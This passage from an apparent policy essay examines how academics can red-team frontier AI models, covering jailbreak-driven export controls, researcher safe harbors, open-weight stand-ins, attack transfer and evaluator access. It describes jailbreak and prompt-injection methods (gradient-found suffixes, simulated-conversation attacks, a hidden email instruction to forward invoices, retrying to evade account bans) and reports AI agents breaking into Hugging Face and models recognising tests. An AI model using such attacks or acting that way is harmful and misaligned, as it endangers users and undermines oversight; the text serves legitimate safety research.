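In June 2026, outside research on a model's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5, three days after Anthropic released it, and on Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

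The research came from Amazon, whose staff reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Another security researcher made a similar claim, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The administration reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* mentions two other reported causes: a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and concern that China had access to Mythos.

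The parties agree that the researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but they disagree about whether it was dangerous. Anthropic confirmed that the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. But it said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also said that it designed Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and that the Amazon technique only got past the blocks on requests within that margin.

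Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read the research and described it as ordinary defensive work, the kind programmers do when they find and fix bugs. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, and Moussouris got her copy from Anthropic. Anthropic's claim about weaker models is still fairly persuasive, because Amazon and the government both had the report and could repeat the comparison. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. That decision doesn't show how serious the original risk was, because officials may have concluded either that it was small or that the new classifier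 had dealt with a serious one.

Stamos organized an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, asking the government to reverse the restriction. He told Axios that the restriction had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Axios described a wider worry about "unwritten rules". The government had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it would act, and it took no action against OpenAI's comparable Daybreak service. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who favors more scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that such decisions needed "clear rules and consistent standards".

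The letter's signers were mainly concerned about people who use AI to defend software. Red teamers have another worry: when they report a modest flaw, they can't tell whether the company will quietly fix it or the government will cut off access to the model worldwide. They may also draw unpleasant public attention. After a security expert helped Anthropic assess Amazon's findings, the administration called the expert a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Amazon can withstand such problems much more easily than a doctoral student can.

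The shutdown also stopped academic study of Fable 5 until July 1, when Anthropic restored access. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the result could have been worse for some laboratories, because members of the same research group could have had different rights to use the model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, who include many graduate students in computer science.

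Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easily someone could find it or turn it into a real attack. A published scale would help researchers predict how a company will respond to a report. But it would not bind the government, and the companies whose models researchers attack are writing it.

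### Telling researchers from impostors

Companies have a good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a month, and 200 of them belong to real researchers. If users could avoid a ban by saying "this is research", the other 9,800 would say it too, and 98 percent of the claims would be false.

Bans matter even where filters are strong, because they limit how often an attacker can retry an attack that rarely works. An impostor whose account can't be banned would therefore gain a good deal, even if the company left every filter on.

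This objection is much weaker against a legal safe harbor, because the protection depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterward. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would have broken the rules and could not claim protection, whatever they called themselves.

For the technical safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their names, institution, API key, topic and dates before they start, along with the sensitive subjects they expect to raise. If the account was flagged, the company would check whether the institution was on an agreed list, whether the violations matched the registered plan, and whether the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. A student who registered a study of dialect bias but asked for nerve agent recipes would fail the second check. The company could still suspend a doubtful account, but it would have to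 contact the supervisor or institution and allow an appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer within about 30 days.

Universities or other trusted bodies could also approve researchers in place of the AI company and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Outside approval would reduce an AI company's power to favor friendly researchers, though the company could still refuse to work with institutions that employ its critics.

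How well this works depends on how few impostors get through. In the example above, a check that accepts 90 percent of the real researchers and 1 percent of everyone else would approve 180 researchers and 98 impostors. If it accepted only 0.1 percent of everyone else, it would approve about ten impostors. Even ten may be too many for work on biological weapons. But impostors could do little harm with permission to test a chatbot for stereotypes, so a company could reasonably ask for much less proof from people applying to do that.

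Anthropic's trouble with nationality in June 2026 shows that a company may know little about its ordinary users. Registering a few thousand volunteers is a far smaller task than checking every user, and companies already vet some customers for cybersecurity work. Longpre and colleagues concede that their proposal needs a fuller answer to its critics and more evidence about the trade-off with misuse.

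Registration through institutions would also exclude some capable testers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed practitioners including an entrepreneur in India and a high school student in China, who had both created red teaming datasets. Neither would have an obvious university department to vouch for them. Longpre and colleagues would accept nonprofits with a record of trusted research, such as EleutherAI, but someone working alone would still need to find an institution willing to take responsibility for their account.

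## Open-weight models as a substitute

An academic who can't access the internals of a closed model can download an open-weight model and use every technique in the table of access levels on it, from handwritten prompts to fine-tuning with any loss function. This is the strongest objection to the claim that academics depend on companies.

Machine learning researchers were already working this way before ChatGPT. Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, almost 3 percent of that year's papers.

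A downloaded copy of an open-weight model avoids most of the problems with APIs. The developer can't alter or retire it, so a second laboratory can load the same files, send the same prompts and get almost the same answers, though small numerical differences between chips may change a few words. A company also can't cut off access by closing an account, so the laboratory that OpenAI reportedly banned could have generated its harmful content on its own machines.

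The license need not be an obstacle either. In early December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's license lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute it, with extra conditions only for large commercial users. Academics still depend on Moonshot to release the weights, but it can't take back copies already downloaded.

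### The hardware for 2.8 trillion parameters

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released for download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as K3.1 Pro. It is a "mixture of experts", a model that has many alternative blocks of weights (experts) but uses only a few at a time. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. About 104 billion parameters, less than 4 percent of the total, are used to compute each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

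Moonshot stores most of the weights in 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 GB

When the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the model, the actual files took up 1,561 GB, partly because some weights have higher precision. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone require 20 of them. The model also needs memory for activations and for the text it is processing. *Kimi K3*, a setup guide from the makers of SGLang, a program for running language models, specifies 32 H100s or eight of the newer B300s. Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for 32 H100s, or $1,536 a day.

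Fine-tuning all the weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, 2 for its gradient, and 8 for two running averages that determine the size of each adjustment.

2.8 trillion × 16 bytes = 44,800 GB

A method that uses less memory keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. An adapter 0.1 percent of the model's size has 2.8 billion parameters and needs about 45 GB of memory to train. The original weights can stay compressed if the software can compute gradients through them. Otherwise the researcher has to expand them to 2 bytes each.

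| Task | Memory | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model as released | 1,561 GB | 20 |
| Training an adapter, compressed weights | 1,606 GB | 21 |
| Training an adapter, expanded weights | 5,645 GB | 71 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 44,800 GB | 560 |

These are minimums because they leave out the activations. Even so, full fine-tuning takes more than twice the memory of the Center for AI Safety's entire cluster. At Hyperstack's rate of $2 per chip per hour, renting 560 H100s would cost $26,880 a day.

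Running the model or training an adapter costs much less because a laboratory can rent the chips for only as long as it needs them. The fine-tuning attacks in Che and colleagues' experiment took at most 16 training steps, so a similar attack on K3 might need only a day or two of computing. Getting the software to work could easily take longer. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes abandoning one program because of a memory bug and getting the model to run with another.

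Many academics use much smaller models, which are enough for some questions. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and fits on a single consumer graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for such cards were a year or less behind the strongest models (*Open-weight models*).

### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test favors open-weight models because it can count them as level even when their estimated score is lower. When the researchers required a higher score,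 the lag grew to six months.

Both figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The index also leaves out closed models that companies haven't released.

The lag changes with every release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days later (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). By December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind and scored 337 to Fable 5.2's 368.

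The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months in cyberattack skills. The lag had been six to ten months in 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and warns against applying either result to other abilities.

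A developer can also deliberately weaken an open-weight model. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training and says the released model solves 81 percent of the problems on one of its internal tests, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. K3.1 Pro's general scores are close to those of closed models, but a student who used it to estimate how much those models can help a hacker would probably underestimate them.

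Suppose a doctoral student chooses the best open-weight model in January and publishes the study a year later. If the model was four to six months behind closed models at the start, the paper describes a level of ability that closed models reached 16 to 18 months before publication. If the student had tested the newest closed model instead, the results would still have been a year old. Most of the delay comes from doing and publishing the research, which better access would not shorten.

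Epoch's scores show how quickly the gap between open-weight and closed models can widen during a study. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released in December 2025, scored 146, while Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released two weeks earlier, scored 153. By late April, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159, so the gap for a student still using DeepSeek-V3.2 had grown from 7 points to 13 in less than five months.

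The delay matters more for faults that come with greater ability, because an old model may lack them. For example, a model that can't read a cipher is safe from attacks written in it, and a model that never recognizes a test can't behave better because it is being tested. The delay matters less for a fault that has persisted through several generations. The student can also rerun automated attacks on a newer open-weight model shortly before publication, and readers can still check the original result on the old model.

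Neither index measures how well a model resists attack, and the gap between open and closed systems may be more than a few months in this respect. AISI's testers met little resistance from recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in a joint British and American evaluation, according to TechInformed.

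### Whether attacks transfer

An attack developed on one model transfers if it also works on another. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients from open-weight models to find strings of text that also got past the safeguards of closed chatbots. Their result gave academics a good reason to use open-weight models as stand-ins, but companies have since replaced those chatbots and added new safeguards.

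Transfer has often proved unreliable. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) offers one explanation, which is that models differ in which words of a request influence them most. In a request to build a bomb, two models may give different weight to "build" and "bomb". An attack that draws the first model's attention away from the dangerous words may fail to do so in the second, which then refuses.

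If this is right, attacks should transfer better between models that process requests in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested this on all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open-weight models from three families. It measured similarity by comparing the models' activations about four fifths of the way through their layers. Strong jailbreaks transferred between some dissimilar models, but no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

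Academics can't use this finding to choose the best stand-in for Claude or GPT, because the comparison requires both models' activations. They can only guess from what they know about how the models were made. For example, The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If that is true, Moonshot's Kimi may resemble Claude more closely than other open-weight models do, and attacks may transfer better between them, but both steps of that argument are unproven.

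Two measurements from 2026 differ widely on how often attacks developed on open-weight models transfer to closed systems. *JailBound* (2026) tested attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on other models. The transfer rate was 56.5 percent for a larger model in the same series and 60.6 percent for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, but between 24.0 and 50.2 percent for four of Meta's Llama models. Rates were in the lowest range for systems from OpenAI and Anthropic and in the middle for Google's Gemini models.

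*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports far more success with attacks that place a simulated conversation before the harmful request. The researchers developed the attacks on one open-weight model and replayed them unchanged through public APIs. On models from OpenAI and Google, about three quarters of the attacks produced harmful content, and fewer than a quarter produced a reply in the most harmful category.

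The two studies used different attacks, models and scoring, so their rates aren't directly comparable. A rate for replayed attacks also depends on which attacks the researchers chose to replay. Together the studies suggest that some attacks often transfer to current closed systems and others rarely do, and that a researcher can't assume a given attack will or won't transfer.

In *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks developed on stronger open-weight models often worked on smaller ones, while the largest open-weight model was much less vulnerable to attacks developed on other models. This favors large models as substitutes for closed models, so hardware still matters. A student with a single graphics card can develop attacks on an eight-billion-parameter model, but those attacks may be less likely to work on a leading closed model.

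Testing whether 500 attacks transfer to the closed system would cost only $6 at the $4 and $20 prices assumed earlier, if each attack and each reply is 500 tokens long. If only 2 percent work, the student still has ten working attacks. But the test requires an account, and sending 500 jailbreaks in an afternoon could well get that account banned. Open-weight models therefore let academics do the long work of developing attacks without permission, but academics still need access to the closed system to confirm that the attacks work on it.

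### What the weights leave out

An open-weight model doesn't come with the company's classifiers. The Russian article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that when the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model, it warned that users who host the model themselves don't get the safeguards on its API and must add their own. If a student found that Large 4 answers dangerous questions written in a cipher, a closed model might answer them too, but its company's filter could block every one. The student could put a freely available classifier in front of Large 4, but that would test a different classifier from the company's.

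Open-weight models also lack account monitoring, so testing on them makes persistent attacks look easier than they are against a company's hosted model. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of working on each independent try, someone with a downloaded model can make 500 tries and has a 99 percent chance of at least one success. If a company flags every try and closes the account after 20, an attacker with one account has an 18 percent chance. A student can't find out from the weights where the company's limit is, or whether it would connect several accounts to the same person.

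Many products also let a model read email, browse the web or run code, and the danger then depends on the software around the model. For example, an attacker might send an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's invoices. A student can connect Kimi to a test mailbox and see whether it obeys. A commercial assistant's response may depend on how it labels incoming text and whether it asks the user before sending anything. The student's test can show that the attack is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often the attack would work on the commercial assistant.

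The weights also don't reveal what a developer trained a model on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full description of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If Kimi gives worse advice to speakers of a minority dialect, a student can look for the cause in the activations but can't search the training data for it. There are exceptions, such as a model that a public consortium in Switzerland released with its weights, data and training code. A researcher could trace a fault in that model back to the text it learned from, but still wouldn't know what Anthropic or OpenAI trained their models on.

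Some company decisions affect only one product, so experiments on other models can't reveal them. For example, Anthropic secretly limited Claude Fable 5's help with AI research.

### Which results carry over to closed systems

Open-weight models are a good substitute for studying how language models fail in general, so the third premise, that academics depend on company interfaces and permission, is too broad. A researcher who invents an attack, or explains how refusals work inside a model, can do most of the work on downloaded weights. Open-weight models are a poor substitute for judging a particular company's product, so a researcher who wants to say how safe ChatGPT is for teenagers has to test ChatGPT itself.

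Red-teaming methods carry over from open-weight models to closed ones better than other findings do. If gradient search finds faults in several families of open-weight models, a company's staff can run it on their own closed model with little modification. A particular attack is known to carry over once somebody has shown that it works on the closed model, however different the two models are.

An attack's success rate on one model is a poor estimate of its rate on another. *JailBound*'s rates ranged from 24.0 to 60.6 percent even among Llama and Qwen models. Failed attacks don't show that a closed model is safe, either. Claude may be vulnerable to an attack that Kimi resists, and even if every attack developed on Kimi fails against Claude, Claude may have weaknesses that Kimi lacks.

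Outsiders can't check whether some results from open-weight models also hold for closed ones. Che and colleagues showed that brief fine-tuning can restore knowledge that several unlearning methods seemed to have removed. A company that uses the same methods on a closed model should expect the same problem, but academics usually don't know which methods it uses and can't run the fine-tuning to check. Explanations of a model's behavior are also hard to check. If suppressing Kimi's internal representation of being tested made it deceive more often, a student couldn't find out whether the same was true of Claude.

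## Special access: who gets it and on what terms

Some AI companies give certain outsiders more than public API access, which lets them check whether a finding from open-weight models also holds for a closed one. They may get free queries, a model before its release, a version without its usual safeguards, or a desk in the company's offices. The company usually decides who gets this access, and few of the known recipients are universities.

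### Credits and invitations

The cheapest special access a company can offer is free additional use of a model it already sells. According to DIGIT, Anthropic offered up to 50 science projects up to $30,000 each in Claude credits in the summer of 2026. It gave priority to biology and biomedical research, and the projects were due to run for three months from September 1. Modal, a cloud computing company, offered some of them up to $2,000 worth of computing.

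A university laboratory could well win such a grant. At the $4 and $20 prices assumed earlier, $30,000 buys 2.5 million question-answer pairs, with 500 tokens for each question and 500 for each answer. That is almost enough for the test with three million questions. But the program was for people who use Claude to do science, and a group that wanted to attack Claude would not have fit that purpose well. Unless the grant includes an exemption, the laboratory is also subject to the same filters and usage policy as any other customer.

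Invited red teamers can get much deeper access for a short time. In a March 2026 exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an Anthropic employee started the collaboration. A university group had no advertised program to apply to and would have needed to know someone at Anthropic.

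Personal contacts also helped in 2023. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay about what AI companies let outsiders use, recalls that people could get the base version of GPT-4, not yet trained to follow instructions, by sending a Slack message. Few wanted it because the finished model was much more useful. The commenter adds that companies have been less generous with helpful-only models, which red teamers would value more. Another participant warns that access to any unreleased model may now also require government approval.

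Firms that test models under contract have less freedom to publish than academics usually expect. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Signing such a contract is riskier for a doctoral student who needs a publishable thesis than for a consulting firm whose client has paid for the work.

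### Vetted access for cybersecurity

Organizations that defend software can use models that the public can't. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 40 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks*, the program's 12 launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits. Divided equally, the full amount would be $2.5 million per organization, 83 times the largest science grant.

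Anthropic used the same program for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1 with relaxed safeguards. Only Glasswing organizations could use the model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Glasswing members have access so they can find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. They learn a good deal about Mythos in the process, but a bank that sees it behave strangely has little reason to run 3,000 controlled trials and publish the results. Red teaming the model would be a separate project, which the program's rules may not cover.

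OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also take applications from outside organizations. A university group that studies software security might qualify for one of them, but a group that wanted to measure how well Claude Fable 5 does AI research probably would not. The commenter who mentioned the two programs in *Model access for third-parties* did not recall an equivalent for the safeguards on AI research.

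### A week with an unreleased model

Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. The number of queries was probably not the main limit, since a team sending ten a second could send six million in a week. Interpreting a surprising answer takes longer than getting one. When Apollo suspected that Sonnet 4.5 had recognized its tests, the obvious next step was to design less recognizable ones, which is hard to do well with only a few days left.

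METR's early work on GPT-4 had a similar problem. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's statement that it still had to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. METR described its early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as a pilot of informal procedures. It had received computing credits and some non-public access, but no formal commitment from any company.

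By June 2026, METR had much better conditions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR evaluated it without the model's usual safeguards. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* call this "railfree" access. It let METR largely rule out refusals as the cause of failed tasks.

Apollo had no such arrangement for Fable 5. A participant in the same discussion reported that Apollo could use the model only with its strict classifiers for AI research in place. A METR employee wrote that having to work under those classifiers permanently would be "pretty bad" for METR's measurements of the same ability. Access for specialist evaluators therefore differs from company to company and from model to model.

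Evaluators don't always disclose their special access. One participant gave two reasons for this secrecy: disclosure makes an organization a target for hackers, and it brings the company requests from others who want the same access. Others found the second reason unconvincing, since a company can easily refuse a request. The secrecy further disadvantages academics, because it is hard to ask for an arrangement that nobody has disclosed.

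METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free tokens from companies, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It can afford this because donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. Its publication terms have also improved. The pilot agreements behind the *Frontier Risk Report* gave the participating companies no right to approve the industry-wide publication.

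An evaluator with early access can also publish early. The summary of METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, the day Anthropic launched the model. A doctoral student with the same question could only start work that day. OpenAI has warned that early access can favor the researchers a company chooses. The advantage grows if the chosen group builds a reputation on such results and is then more likely to be picked for the next model.

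### Governments as testers

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Most outsiders will never see that many before release. The public pays for this work, and companies take part voluntarily. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has similar voluntary agreements with developers, and its mandate has focused on national security since 2025.

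In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. The testing arrangement was voluntary, and this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to the model. British officials quoted by the *Financial Times* saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

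Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic released more models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official defended it as existing policy for every new frontier model. That seems inconsistent with AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless US officials had already finished theirs.

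The British government announced on October 12 that AISI would keep its early access after all. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but he would not promise that the deal would last, because Britain relied on someone else's technology.

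If a government with a well-funded testing institute can lose access for a month, a university has no reason to expect more reliable access. Academics can benefit from government testing by working for an institute or joining one of its projects, but they then test what the institute has agreed to test, and another country's government may decide when they can begin.

### Evaluators inside the company

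In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their organizations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. The terms that followed were more complicated. According to a Reuters report on NDTV's website, Anthropic is developing three tiers:

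| Tier | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic has to approve the report |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can require redactions and the evaluator can challenge them in public |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as in the second tier |

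METR is in the third tier. Anthropic can't veto its findings about risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

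The right to redact matters because a trade secret can also be the best evidence of a risk. Suppose METR found that a particular training method made Claude more deceptive. METR could publish the finding, but Anthropic might insist on removing the description of the method. Although the public would still get the warning, academics could not repeat the experiment or find out whether other companies' models have the same fault.

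Negotiations over these terms continued into October. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, and by October 8 Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports but would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

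Both companies also feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic will pay Faculty, Accenture's AI business, directly for its work, while the nonprofits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, as Faculty's parent company, does not meet that condition.

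Evaluators can face subtler pressure than a veto. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by its findings. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected how they wrote and redacted the report.

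That admission is good evidence of a conflict, because METR and Redwood had nothing to gain from making it. An academic who tests a public model doesn't risk losing an invitation from the company, though the company may still close their account.

METR has continued to publish since October, and lists reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, one on October 20 about misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings and one on November 5 about automated research. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring data and a staff survey that the public can't see, so readers have to take much of it on trust. In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

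A university group would have trouble meeting the terms even if a company invited it. It would need people who could leave their teaching or coursework for months, a secure way to handle confidential material, and its own funding if it didn't want to take the company's money. Its members would also have to accept redactions, and perhaps a ban on similar work at other companies. A large research center might be able to meet these terms, but a professor with four doctoral students probably couldn't.

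### What the European code asks for

Companies that make general-purpose AI and sign the European Union's code of practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, appropriate information about it and enough time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but that the code doesn't specify what each requires. Their three access levels are an attempt to fill that gap.

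The code is more definite about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo had less than a quarter of that with Sonnet 4.5. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* adds that evaluators under the code are supposed to get versions with minimal safeguards. If so, and if Apollo was acting as an evaluator under the code, it would have had a good argument for testing Fable 5 without its classifiers.

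Companies can object that a month of testing delays a release and takes up staff time. The model may also change during that month, so that evaluators approve a version that is never released. A second, shorter round on the final version would catch many of the differences, since the tests would already exist and the evaluators would know which earlier results were worrying.

Academics gain little directly. The duties concern evaluators who assess a model's risks, and running a study through an ordinary API account doesn't make a student an evaluator. A university group would benefit if a signatory accepted it as an evaluator, but 20 business days is short for research that usually takes months. Better evaluations would help academics indirectly, because they could learn more from the published reports about what the company's own tests had missed.

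### Research interfaces and stolen weights

Companies could let many more people study a model's internals without handing over the weights. Under a scheme researchers call structured access, the model stays on the company's servers and an outsider sends instructions through a special API. A student might request the gradients of a 20-token prompt, or have the server suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and then run 500 prompts. The server would do the calculation and return the results.

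The main objection is theft. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of some closed models from log-probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients would make it easier to reconstruct other parts. Hurel and colleagues call this capability reconstruction. It is one of seven security risks they identified through workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The others include theft of the whole model, tampering with it, stolen passwords or keys, and accounts that stay open after an evaluation has ended. Google supported the project, which was run at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense research institute.

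A limit on how much data leaves the server would make copying a large model very slow. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 GB. If a closed model were the same size and each research group could download 1 GB of results a day, copying it would take

1,400 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,400 days

or almost four years, even if every byte that came back were a piece of the weights. The same limit would leave plenty of room for research. The gradient for the 20-token prompt has 81,920 numbers, which at 2 bytes each come to about 164 kilobytes, so a group could download some 6,100 gradients a day. That is enough for 12 attacks of 500 steps each.

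Such a limit does much less to protect small secrets, such as the width of a model, which is a single number. A company that considers its architecture valuable would have to withhold some kinds of result, add a little random noise to them or accept the loss of secrecy. Hurel and colleagues recommend matching the controls to the type of access. They rate how severe each security risk would be for six types of access, from ordinary queries to training data and computing infrastructure. They then list technical, procedural and contractual measures and say whether the company or the evaluator is responsible for each.

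A contributor to the discussion of *Model access for third-parties* expects AI companies to rely less on trusting their employees over time, and so to build internal tools that stay safe even if a spy uses them. Letting outsiders use those tools would then add little burden. The contributor suggests that total risk need not rise if a fifth as many outsiders as employees had access.

A company with 1,000 employees that gives access to 200 outside researchers goes from 1,000 users to 1,200. If every user is equally likely to leak something, the company has to cut the risk per user by about 17 percent, to 1,000/1,200 of the old level, to keep the expected number of leaks the same. Better tools could plausibly achieve that, but a single leak of complete weights would do so much damage that a company may not be willing to judge the risk by the expected number of leaks.

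Companies have also taken some of this risk voluntarily. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had tested each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well on jailbreak tests, and Anthropic found worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. Neither company shared its weights, but if a direct competitor can test a model with fewer safeguards, the risk to trade secrets can't be the whole reason for refusing a university the same conditions.

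### Searching data without seeing it

Secure enclaves could let researchers answer questions about data that a company won't show to anyone. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read while the enclave is running. The company puts in its fine-tuning data, the researcher puts in a search program, and both agree beforehand on what may come out. For example, the enclave could return only the number of the 500 AdvBench prompts that appear in the data. The company wouldn't have to reveal its dataset, and a researcher with a private set of test prompts wouldn't have to reveal those either.

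A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one side prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company might prove that a published test score came from the model it sells, while keeping the weights secret.

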